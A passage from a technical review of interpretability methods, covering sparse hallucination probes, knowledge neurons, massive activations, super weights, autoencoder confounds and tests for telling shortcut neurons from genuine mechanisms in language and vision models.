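| Do different datasets and models give the same neurons? | Similarity at or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

Cavus and colleagues call the thresholds "empirical guidelines", and some are harder for small sets of neurons to meet. If resampling replaces one neuron out of ten, the similarity is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, which passes. The probe for web questions had only four neurons, and replacing one of them would give a similarity of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, which fails.

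The first three results are expected from an L1 penalty on correlated units. They mean that the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary, but the signal may still be real. The probes had an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on web questions. However, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so questions that the model always declined to answer could enter the training data as hallucinations. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from recognising refusals.

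In the fifth check, the biomedical and web probes had no neurons in common, yet the biomedical probe scored 0.646 on web questions and the web probe scored 0.809 on biomedical ones. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information, which weakens the argument that selecting different neurons in different domains reveals separate mechanisms.

A few neurons did recur. The probes selected one in layer 16 for both trivia and biomedical questions, and again in a version of the model trained for medicine. Cavus and colleagues consider it the strongest candidate for a shared role, but did not test it on its own.

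### What happens when the neurons are suppressed

The fourth check tests most directly whether the model uses the neurons. Gemma 3 4B answered 49.6% of trivia questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 47.2% when Cavus and colleagues zeroed the nine selected neurons and to 48.2% when they zeroed random neurons, so only one point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the selected neurons. The significance test compared zeroing the selected neurons with the normal model, so it does not show that this one-point difference is more than chance.

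Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy, though it might be expected to raise it if they cause false answers. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If the neurons encode over-compliance, suppressing them might make the model decline questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The drop from suppression could also reflect general damage to the model, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they did not test its other abilities.

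Vaddi and Vaddi found no clear effect. Zeroing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest the neurons are good markers of hallucination but have too little influence to control it. The original study measured compliance instead of accuracy, so the neurons could still affect how readily a model goes along with a user.

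### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already warned that a probe can find information the model does not use. They studied properties such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT, an earlier language model that represents each word with 768 numbers in each layer. They treated each number as a neuron and compared three ways of ranking neurons.

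They warn that a probe's accuracy depends on both the neurons and the classifier trained on them. In some cases, one classifier did better with the neurons ranked as least important than another did with its own top-ranked neurons. The better classifier did this partly by memorising which label belonged to which word.

Antverg and Belinkov then changed neurons' activations to see which neurons the model used. The ranking that gave the best probes with few neurons was generally less effective for this than a simple ranking by the difference between the average activations for each label. For gender in Spanish, they took the top 50 neurons from the simple ranking and shifted their activations from the average for one gender towards the average for the other. The model then got 49% of words wrong, and for 37% of all words it predicted the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons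 caused errors for only 1% of words, none of them in gender.

If zeroing neurons doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. This also applies to the hallucination neurons, although tripling their activations had little effect either. Shifting their activations from the average on false answers towards the average on true ones would more closely match the Spanish experiment.

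### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) made an earlier claim of this kind about "knowledge neurons", arguing that a language model stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in about two to five neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. The method uses gradients instead of a probe, but it raises a similar problem, because the search adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain. The small number is therefore partly built into the method.

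In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". When Niu and colleagues zeroed the plural neuron, plural words such as "several" became less likely, and so did "scattered". "Scattered" can grammatically modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to track word co-occurrence, which is close to a shortcut, as well as the grammatical rule.

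But BERT did not depend heavily on these neurons. Suppressing them changed many probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. The final decision depends on the rest of the model, even though these neurons carry a lot of information about number.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It repeated the search on 20 factual prompts with different answers, and eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Neurons that stored particular facts should have differed from prompt to prompt. Zeroing the top 20 also raised the probability of the right answer by an average of eight percentage points.

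*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides some evidence that individual neurons can be specific to a subject. It reports neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one person or thing, even when its name is misspelled or in another language. For many subjects, activating the matching neuron at a placeholder let the model retrieve facts about that subject, while activating the wrong neuron worked less well. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

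### Pruning features that look spurious

If a sparse probe fails on new data because some of its inputs are spurious, removing them should help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this with probes that read autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, on three tasks where the probes did badly after a distribution shift. For each task, they took the eight features that differed most between the two classes. One AI model described the features, and another ranked them by relevance, with those that seemed spurious last.

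Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. In the third task, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the probe needed all eight features. Even where pruning helped, the gain was much smaller than the loss from the shift. Removing features had worked far better for the profession classifier, where gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data.

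In the task with the smaller gain, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted data were French translations. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it responded to the English phrase and not to its French equivalent. The feature was relevant to the task, so there was nothing spurious to prune, but it did not generalize to French.

In another task, a single feature was a clear shortcut. It distinguished AI-written text from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

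A search on one dataset can also miss features that would work better on others. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. The features they selected on one dataset worked on some new datasets and failed on others, although different features in the same layer worked well where the selected ones failed. Combining more of the selected features improved results on the original dataset but not on the new ones.

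Hallucination probes may be least reliable for errors caused by spurious correlations. In controlled experiments, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that such correlations in training data can lead models to give false answers with high confidence, and that methods based on a model's internal activations struggle to detect these answers. A set of neurons that predicts ordinary mistakes could therefore miss them.

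### How many neurons a probe needs

The number of neurons selected depends heavily on how researchers fit the probe. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons using trivia questions, while Cavus and colleagues selected nine or ten. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the sparsity penalty partly so that suppressing the neurons would barely reduce accuracy on TriviaQA. Vaddi and Vaddi found that asking a model to reason step by step changed the number of neurons selected on trivia from 131 to 55 in one model and from 71 to 171 in another.

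A small set can also predict well when the information is spread over many neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons all carry the same signal, each with independent noise as large as the signal itself. The average of k of these neurons has a correlation with the signal of

√(k ÷ (k + 1)).

This is 0.71 for one neuron, 0.95 for ten and 0.9995 for all 1,000. A probe penalized for each extra neuron would gain little by using more than a few. But if the model uses all 1,000 equally, removing the probe's ten would leave 99% of them. Good predictions from ten neurons therefore do not show that the model depends on those ten.

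## Units that matter for every input

Ablation also finds units that a model needs for almost everything it does. Removing them hurts performance on almost any task a researcher tests, so a task can seem to depend on a few units even when the parts of the model specific to that task are spread over many.

### Massive activations

A transformer's residual stream holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, most of them small. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that many models also have a few very large ones. They call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations always occur at the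 same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

When the researchers zeroed these four massive activations in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing four ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the massive ones to their averages also had no effect, because they hardly vary between texts. The largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean. As with the twelve neurons in the capital-city example, the model relies on these values even though they contain almost no information about the text.

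Not every model depends on its massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
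|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail.

### How they arise and affect attention

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026; a different Sun) traced these values through several models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks add the huge values to the residual stream. Later blocks add much smaller amounts at those coordinates, so the values persist until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them.

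The MLPs in these models multiply two signals computed from the same input, so doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input coordinate triggers this growth. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, this coordinate was 8.8 for the first token, and all the others were below 2. When the researchers fed random numbers into the same MLP, it produced massive activations if the largest number was at that coordinate, but not if it was at either of two other coordinates. Their analysis of the weights shows that, when this input is large enough, one of the MLP's 8,192 neurons produces nearly all of the output, so a massive activation in the residual stream can come from a single neuron.

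The first token reliably triggers massive activations because it can attend only to itself, so early attention layers process it the same way whatever follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models, and at least 98% of the tokens produced massive activations when placed first.

These activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention despite having little relevant meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so when the head has nothing useful to copy, it can put the excess weight on a sink. Before each block processes the residual stream, a normalisation step divides each token's vector by its overall size. If a few values in the vector are enormous, the others shrink to almost nothing. The enormous values also keep nearly the same ratio to each other, so after normalisation these tokens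 have almost identical vectors in every text. Heads can then learn to attend to them by default.

Attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights and added a second normalisation step after each block in some of them. This reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks were almost as common. A model can therefore learn language without massive activations, even though many trained models fail when these are removed.

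### A single weight that a model cannot lose

In some models, removing one weight does similar damage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead left accuracy at 69.2% and perplexity at 6.08. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the single weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

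This "super weight" connects one neuron in an early MLP to one coordinate of the residual stream, where it helps create a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, the coordinate is one of the two that Sun, Chen and colleagues identified. Losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage from removing the weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, average accuracy recovered only to 50.1%. None of the models they examined had more than six super weights.

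*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the weights Yu and colleagues listed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on simple science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could apparently still choose among four given answers even though it could no longer predict text.

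In five other models, removing weights chosen for their large size had no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest weight. They had searched for super weights by looking for spikes in the activations.

### Why every task can look concentrated

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about birds correctly. It uses 1,000 neurons that each contribute a little, and one general neuron that it needs to produce any sensible text. Removing the general neuron lowers accuracy to 25%, while removing any other neuron lowers it by a tenth of a point. The general neuron therefore ranks far ahead of the others by ablation damage, but it would also rank first for questions about capitals or chemistry. A researcher who tested only questions about birds might wrongly conclude that this neuron alone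 decides them, or, if they already suspected a shortcut, that this neuron implements it.

Comparing the damage with that from other units does not prevent this mistake. Zeroing ordinary activations cost LLaMA2-7B nothing, so by the measure of necessity defined earlier, its four massive activations score

(69.0 − 36.8) ÷ 69.0 = 0.47

on average across five different tests. They count as decisive units, although they are not specific to any of the tests.

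Testing the same units on unrelated tasks would reveal the problem, as long as the comparison accounts for correct guesses. The table shows how Llama-7B's accuracy on five tests changed when Yu and colleagues removed its super weight. The last column gives the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

| Test | Intact | Without the weight | Guessing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
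| Science questions (SciQ) | 94.6% | 39.4% | 25% | 79% |
| Easier science exam questions (ARC-Easy) | 75.3% | 39.6% | 25% | 71% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 78.7% | 59.9% | 50% | 65% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 70.0% | 56.1% | 50% | 69% |
| Likely continuations (HellaSwag) | 56.9% | 30.7% | 25% | 82% |

Correcting for guessing removes most of the difference between the weight's importance for the first test (55 percentage points) and for the pronoun test (14 points). The other two tests were harder science questions, on which the model did worse than guessing, and predicting the last word of a passage, which it almost never did correctly. The weight is necessary for all seven tests, so its importance for any one of them is not evidence of a shortcut.

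### Misleading rankings of autoencoder features

Massive activations can also distort the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to look for shortcuts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which one direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer's activations. They trained several autoencoders on each model from different random starting points, then ranked the features by how much removing each one increased the model's prediction error.

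In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important autoencoder features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Features that really matter to a model should reappear in each autoencoder.

This happens because an autoencoder can build the dominant direction from many different combinations of features. For example, it could represent a signal of 10 along that direction as

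(10, 0) = (5, 3) + (5, −3),

where the second number in each pair is the amount in some other direction. The two unwanted parts cancel. Removing one feature halves the signal and also leaves an error of 3 in the other direction. Another run might use features that cancel in a different direction. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested. The features ranked highly mainly because removing them upset this cancellation.

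An autoencoder can score well on explained variance, the usual measure of its quality, while missing much of the variance outside one dominant direction. If that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, the autoencoder can miss a third of the rest and still explain 99.97% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported explained variance was 99.96%, but the autoencoder missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

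Delisle and Tan corrected this by removing the dominant direction before training an autoencoder and adding it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking also worked and required no retraining.

The profession classifier discussed earlier also relied on a ranking of autoencoder features by their estimated effect. Its language model, Pythia-70M, was not among the seven models in which the most important features recurred less often than average. The classifier's improved accuracy on new biographies is also direct evidence that the selected features mattered. A similar search in GPT-2 or Qwen would need the correction.

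### Setting general units aside

Another precaution is to identify general units before looking for task-specific ones, as Shilov and colleagues did with the 17 always-on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They set the threshold at ranking among the five most influential neurons in a layer on 20% of texts. If influence were spread evenly across a layer's 14,336 neurons, a given neuron would rank in the top five on only 0.03% of texts.

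Their sufficiency tests left these neurons running. Otherwise, a group might have failed only because the model had lost something it always needs.

These 17 neurons may not be the source of massive activations, because Shilov and colleagues measured influence only at the last position in each text, while massive activations usually appear at the first token. A list of general units made at one position can miss units that act at another.

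Replacing activations with their averages also keeps constant signals from dominating a ranking, but each average must match the token's position. Suppose one token in 4,096 has an activation of 2,557 and the rest are close to zero. The average over all tokens is about 0.6, so replacing the massive activation with this average would be almost the same as zeroing it. Owen and colleagues avoided this by calculating separate averages for first tokens and later ones.

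### General units that also carry a task feature

In models such as LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations appear in predictable places and the model fails without them, so they are better described as general machinery than as noise. In Phi-4, removing them does little, so they may be mostly a by-product of training.

Some units that matter across many inputs have a clearer function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied coordinates of the last layer that have extreme values on at least half of all inputs, unlike massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. Zeroing 38 of these outlier dimensions in a Qwen model lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in any model. In most of the models, the outlier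 dimensions favour common words such as "the", and the other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. Favouring common words is a sensible default for ordinary text, though it could mislead a model on text with unusual word frequencies.

A general unit can also carry information about a particular task. Showing this requires separating the unit's steady contribution from its variation. Researchers could hold the unit at its average for that position and check whether performance drops more on one task than on others. They could also insert the unit's value from an input with a different answer and see whether the model's answer changes to match. In LLaMA2-7B, setting massive activations to their averages changed accuracy on the five tests by only 0.01 points, which gives no sign that their variation carries information about those tasks.

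Other outlier dimensions do carry task information. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small language models on five tasks with two possible answers. They then tried to predict the answer by checking only whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold. For GPT-2, this rule classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the full model. For RoBERTa, the figures were 63.9% and 94.4%.

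GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions before fine-tuning remained its largest afterwards, and some dimensions were outliers for every task and random seed. A dimension can therefore stand out on every task and still encode the answer to a particular one. Excluding such dimensions in advance could mean missing the one that best predicts the model's decision. But the threshold rule doesn't show whether the model uses that dimension, or whether the encoded answer came from the review's meaning or from a shortcut.

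## Tests that tell the readings apart

A small set of decisive units may implement a compact solution, encode a shortcut, store memorised cases, support the network's general processing, or be an artefact of the selection method. Five tests can narrow down these possibilities. The first checks whether another sample of the data would pick the same units, because there is little point in asking what a unit detects if the selection changes with the sample.

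| Test | What it can rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select the units again with new samples, settings and methods | An accident of selection | Interchangeable units make a real effect look unstable |
| 2. Remove the set, keep it alone, and compare it with random units and on unrelated tasks | Units the model doesn't use, and general machinery | Backup units hide an effect, or unnatural activations create one |
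| 3. Cross the core feature with the suspected shortcut | The wrong account of what the units respond to | The units may respond to something nobody varied |
| 4. Test the model where the suspected link no longer holds | Reliance on that shortcut, if accuracy holds up | Accuracy may fall for other reasons |
| 5. Retrain on balanced data and see whether the model still uses the set | The idea that the task requires these units | Retraining may drop useful duplicates or keep shortcut units to cancel the shortcut |

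### Repeating the selection

Researchers can rerun a search on new samples and use Jaccard similarity to measure how much the results overlap, as in the five diagnostics for sparse probes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits in three small language models. They resampled each dataset 100 times and ran a standard gradient-based search on every sample. The average similarity between two circuits was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the similarity is at least 0.8, which corresponds to sharing 89%.

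Changing the settings of the search could matter even more. In one task, a model had to complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the search found circuits with 10 and 28 connections, which had only three connections in common, a similarity of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, since the similarity could not have exceeded 0.36 (10 ÷ 28). Yet both circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. A set that changes from one search to the next may therefore still contain units that the model uses.

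Some of the instability comes from the search method. Méloux and colleagues found that a connection's exact importance varied between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With a fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Wu, Tonin and Cevher improved the estimate in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) by tracking how much each activation changes at every step between two inputs, instead of assuming equal steps. Their circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from the older method.

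The better method did not make circuits agree across wordings. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for individual subject–verb prompts fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence pattern. Méloux and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.799 after rewording prompts, but they averaged over whole datasets and did not reword the subject–verb task. Repeating a search on new wordings as well as new examples is therefore worthwhile.

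Retraining the network from different starting weights is a stricter check. Channel 12 in one network need not resemble channel 12 in another, so researchers must match units by their behaviour or compare only how many units each network relies on.

If the same neurons are selected in different samples of the data, they probably weren't selected by chance, but they may still detect a spurious feature. Almost any sample of the Waterbirds dataset contains the correlation between bird type and background, so neurons that detect water should be selected repeatedly.

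### Removing, keeping and forcing units

Researchers should next test whether the model uses the set of neurons. They should remove the whole set at once, because other neurons can compensate for the loss of one, and then keep only the set to see how well the model still performs the task. They should compare both results with those for random neurons from the same layers. They should also measure the damage to unrelated tasks, because neurons that the whole network depends on can look decisive for any single task.

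More than one explanation can pass even these checks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with a small example. The input is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing A doesn't change the output, and keeping only A reproduces every output. The same is true of B. "A alone", "B alone" and "both" are therefore equally good explanations by these tests, and preferring the smallest set doesn't settle whether to choose A or B.

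Forcing a unit on can show that an explanation is incomplete. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1. An explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it must have left something out. Forcing B on rules out "A alone" in the same way. A test of a suspected shortcut would therefore set the units to the values they have when the shortcut is present, as well as switching them off.

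### Interventions that create their own effect

An intervention can also make a model appear to use something that it normally ignores. This is a particular risk when researchers search for a direction, or combination of units, that produces the output they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network whose three hidden units have the values

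(x, 0, x)

for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero, so the third does all the work.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 but replace the sum of the first two units with its value from a run on x = 5. The sum rises from 1 to 5, while the difference between the two units stays at 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Editing the third unit would give the same output, but here the increase comes from the second unit, which is inactive on every real input.

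Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions Mary and John and ends just before naming the person John gave something to, so the model should complete it with "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names, then copied in its value from a prompt with the names swapped. This reduced the model's margin for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Copying in all the layer's activations increased the margin by 8%. So the direction had a substantial effect, although the layer as a whole did not seem to help with the task.

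In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". (This Wu is not the one who studied variance in circuits.) They show that the third unit in the small network, plainly the unit that matters, would also fail the same test. After one removes the part that cannot affect the output, copying from x = 5 to x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They add that the disputed direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

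Makelov and colleagues argued that a component can matter without reversing an answer by itself, because several components often contribute to the same decision. That is a fair reason to measure the margin, but it doesn't explain why the direction had an effect that the whole layer lacked. Comparing the direction's effect with the layer's is a useful check whichever side is right about the name.

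*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions produce activations unlike those from real inputs. Some of these differences are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. Two standard measures of how far an edited activation lies from real ones identified these interventions poorly, and did worse than chance on a task about pronouns.

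A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept the activation of each neuron in those layers within its range on real inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was less reliable when only the combination of activations was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for subject–verb agreement when the researchers trained a direction while barring it from the most likely genuine directions. Interventions that use a trained direction therefore need more checking than those that switch off a neuron.

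### Crossing the bird and the background

Once researchers have established that the model uses a unit, they can test what the unit responds to by presenting every combination of the core feature and the suspected shortcut. Suppose a unit has these average activations, which are invented, on Waterbirds images.

| | Land background | Water background | Background effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
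| **Waterbird** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Bird effect** | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

Changing the background from land to water raises the neuron's activation by 0.8 for either bird, while changing the bird from a landbird to a waterbird raises it by only 0.1 on either background. The neuron mainly detects water and responds slightly more to waterbirds than to landbirds.

Without crossed images, we would know only the 0.1 for landbirds on land and the 1.0 for waterbirds on water. The difference is 0.9, and all we could conclude is that

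bird effect + background effect = 0.9.

An effect of 0.9 for the bird and 0 for the background would fit the data just as well as the true effects of 0.1 and 0.8. More photographs of the same two combinations would make the estimate of the 0.9 total more precise, but would not show how much of it comes from the bird and how much from the background.

Even in Waterbirds, the exceptions help only if we look at the four groups separately. With 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background, the unit averages 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96 over all waterbirds and 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 over all landbirds. The gap of 0.82 makes the unit look like an excellent waterbird detector.

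The best crossed images show the same bird on both backgrounds. If waterbirds on land were also smaller or more poorly lit, the comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the background. Averages can also hide a unit that responds to water in some images and to the bird in others, so the individual pairs are worth checking.

To test how the unit's response affects the decision, researchers can take an image of a landbird on land and raise the unit's activation from 0.1 to 0.9, the value it would have on water. If the network's answer moves towards "waterbird", the unit contributes to the shortcut. If the answer moves towards "landbird", the unit may be cancelling background information from other units, as in the earlier example of two units and a colour patch. The activations in the table would be the same in both cases.

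### How far the evidence moves the odds

A short calculation shows why crossed images are worth the trouble. Assume that we start with even odds that a model relies on a shortcut or on a sound rule, and that the earlier tests have excluded the other explanations. To update the odds, we multiply them by

share of shortcut models with this result ÷ share of sound models with this result.

Nobody has measured these shares, so the ones below are invented. "Follows" means that the units respond mainly to that feature.

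| Evidence | Shortcut models | Sound models | Odds of a shortcut | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A small decisive set | 60% | 50% | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| The set also follows the background | 80% | 5% | 19.2 to 1 | 95% |
| The set instead follows the bird | 5% | 80% | 0.075 to 1 | 7% |

Finding a small set of neurons raises the probability of a shortcut by only five points because both kinds of model often have one. If 90% of shortcut models and 45% of sound ones had such a set, the probability would rise to 67%. But in the XOR problem, a small set would be evidence for the correct rule, which needed only four hidden neurons, while the shortcut spread to all of them.

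The crossed result is much stronger evidence because it is far more common in models that rely on spurious features than in sound ones, but this depends on the quality of the test. If 30% of sound models also had decisive units that followed the background, perhaps because they used those units to cancel it, the factor would fall from 16 to 2.7 and the final probability from 95% to 76%. Checking which way the units push the answer lowers that 30% by ruling out models that use them to cancel the background.

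The multiplication also assumes that, within each kind of model, having a small set doesn't affect the crossed result. Multiplying in a later test on the same images is even riskier, because a flaw in those images could affect both results.

### Concepts that go together in text

Crossing is harder in language, where changing one thing can change others too. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

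Ordinary probes identified the concepts about equally well at all correlations up to 0.5, then gradually got worse as the correlation rose. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two concepts that always occur together without further assumptions. In theory, a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough to separate them. The 0.9 in the bird example raises the same problem of separating concepts that occur together.

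The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders and found that most features responded to only one concept. But changing the feature most associated with one concept often affected others. They measured selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the other concepts. With one common type of autoencoder, the average in Pythia-70M was about 0.3, so the combined side effects were more than three times as large as the intended effect. Training the autoencoder on data with weakly correlated concepts did not solve the problem.

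The intervention set each feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, and gentler changes might have had fewer side effects. Even so, the result suggests that a table of activations is not enough, because a unit that responds only to the background can still affect how the network judges lighting or size. Researchers also need to change the unit and measure the effect on each property of the answer separately.

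### Descriptions that change with the dataset

To decide which features to cross, researchers often start with the inputs that activate a unit most, but these can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event, and among sentences from novels, to those about characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

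Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The patterns looked convincing within each dataset. Both judges saw a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from a small cluster of similar sentences, and these clusters differ between datasets. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed.

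The result may be less severe for other units. These "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output, which Arora and colleagues found much less suitable than MLP activations for building small circuits. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next word should also be more consistent, and draws each neuron's examples from at least two datasets, but it acknowledges that a neuron could still respond most strongly in only one kind of text.

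### Comparing with random networks

A good description may also apply to a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The equivalent test for a neural network is to randomise its weights and repeat the whole analysis. If the analysis gives a score, one can calculate

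p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + all random networks).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048.

The paper applied this test to probes that detect whether a film review is positive, using BERT and 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the random networks. Much of the information was apparently already available from the words, and random layers passed it on. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model did reliably better than those on the random networks.

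Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same weakness in automatic descriptions. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with trained and random weights, then had a language model describe the features and use the descriptions to identify the words that activated them. In the larger models, the descriptions often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

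Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "lake" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about lakes.

Doing better than random networks shows that training produced the signal, but not whether the signal is a shortcut. A water detector that the network learned from Waterbirds would also pass this test.

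### Breaking the suspected link

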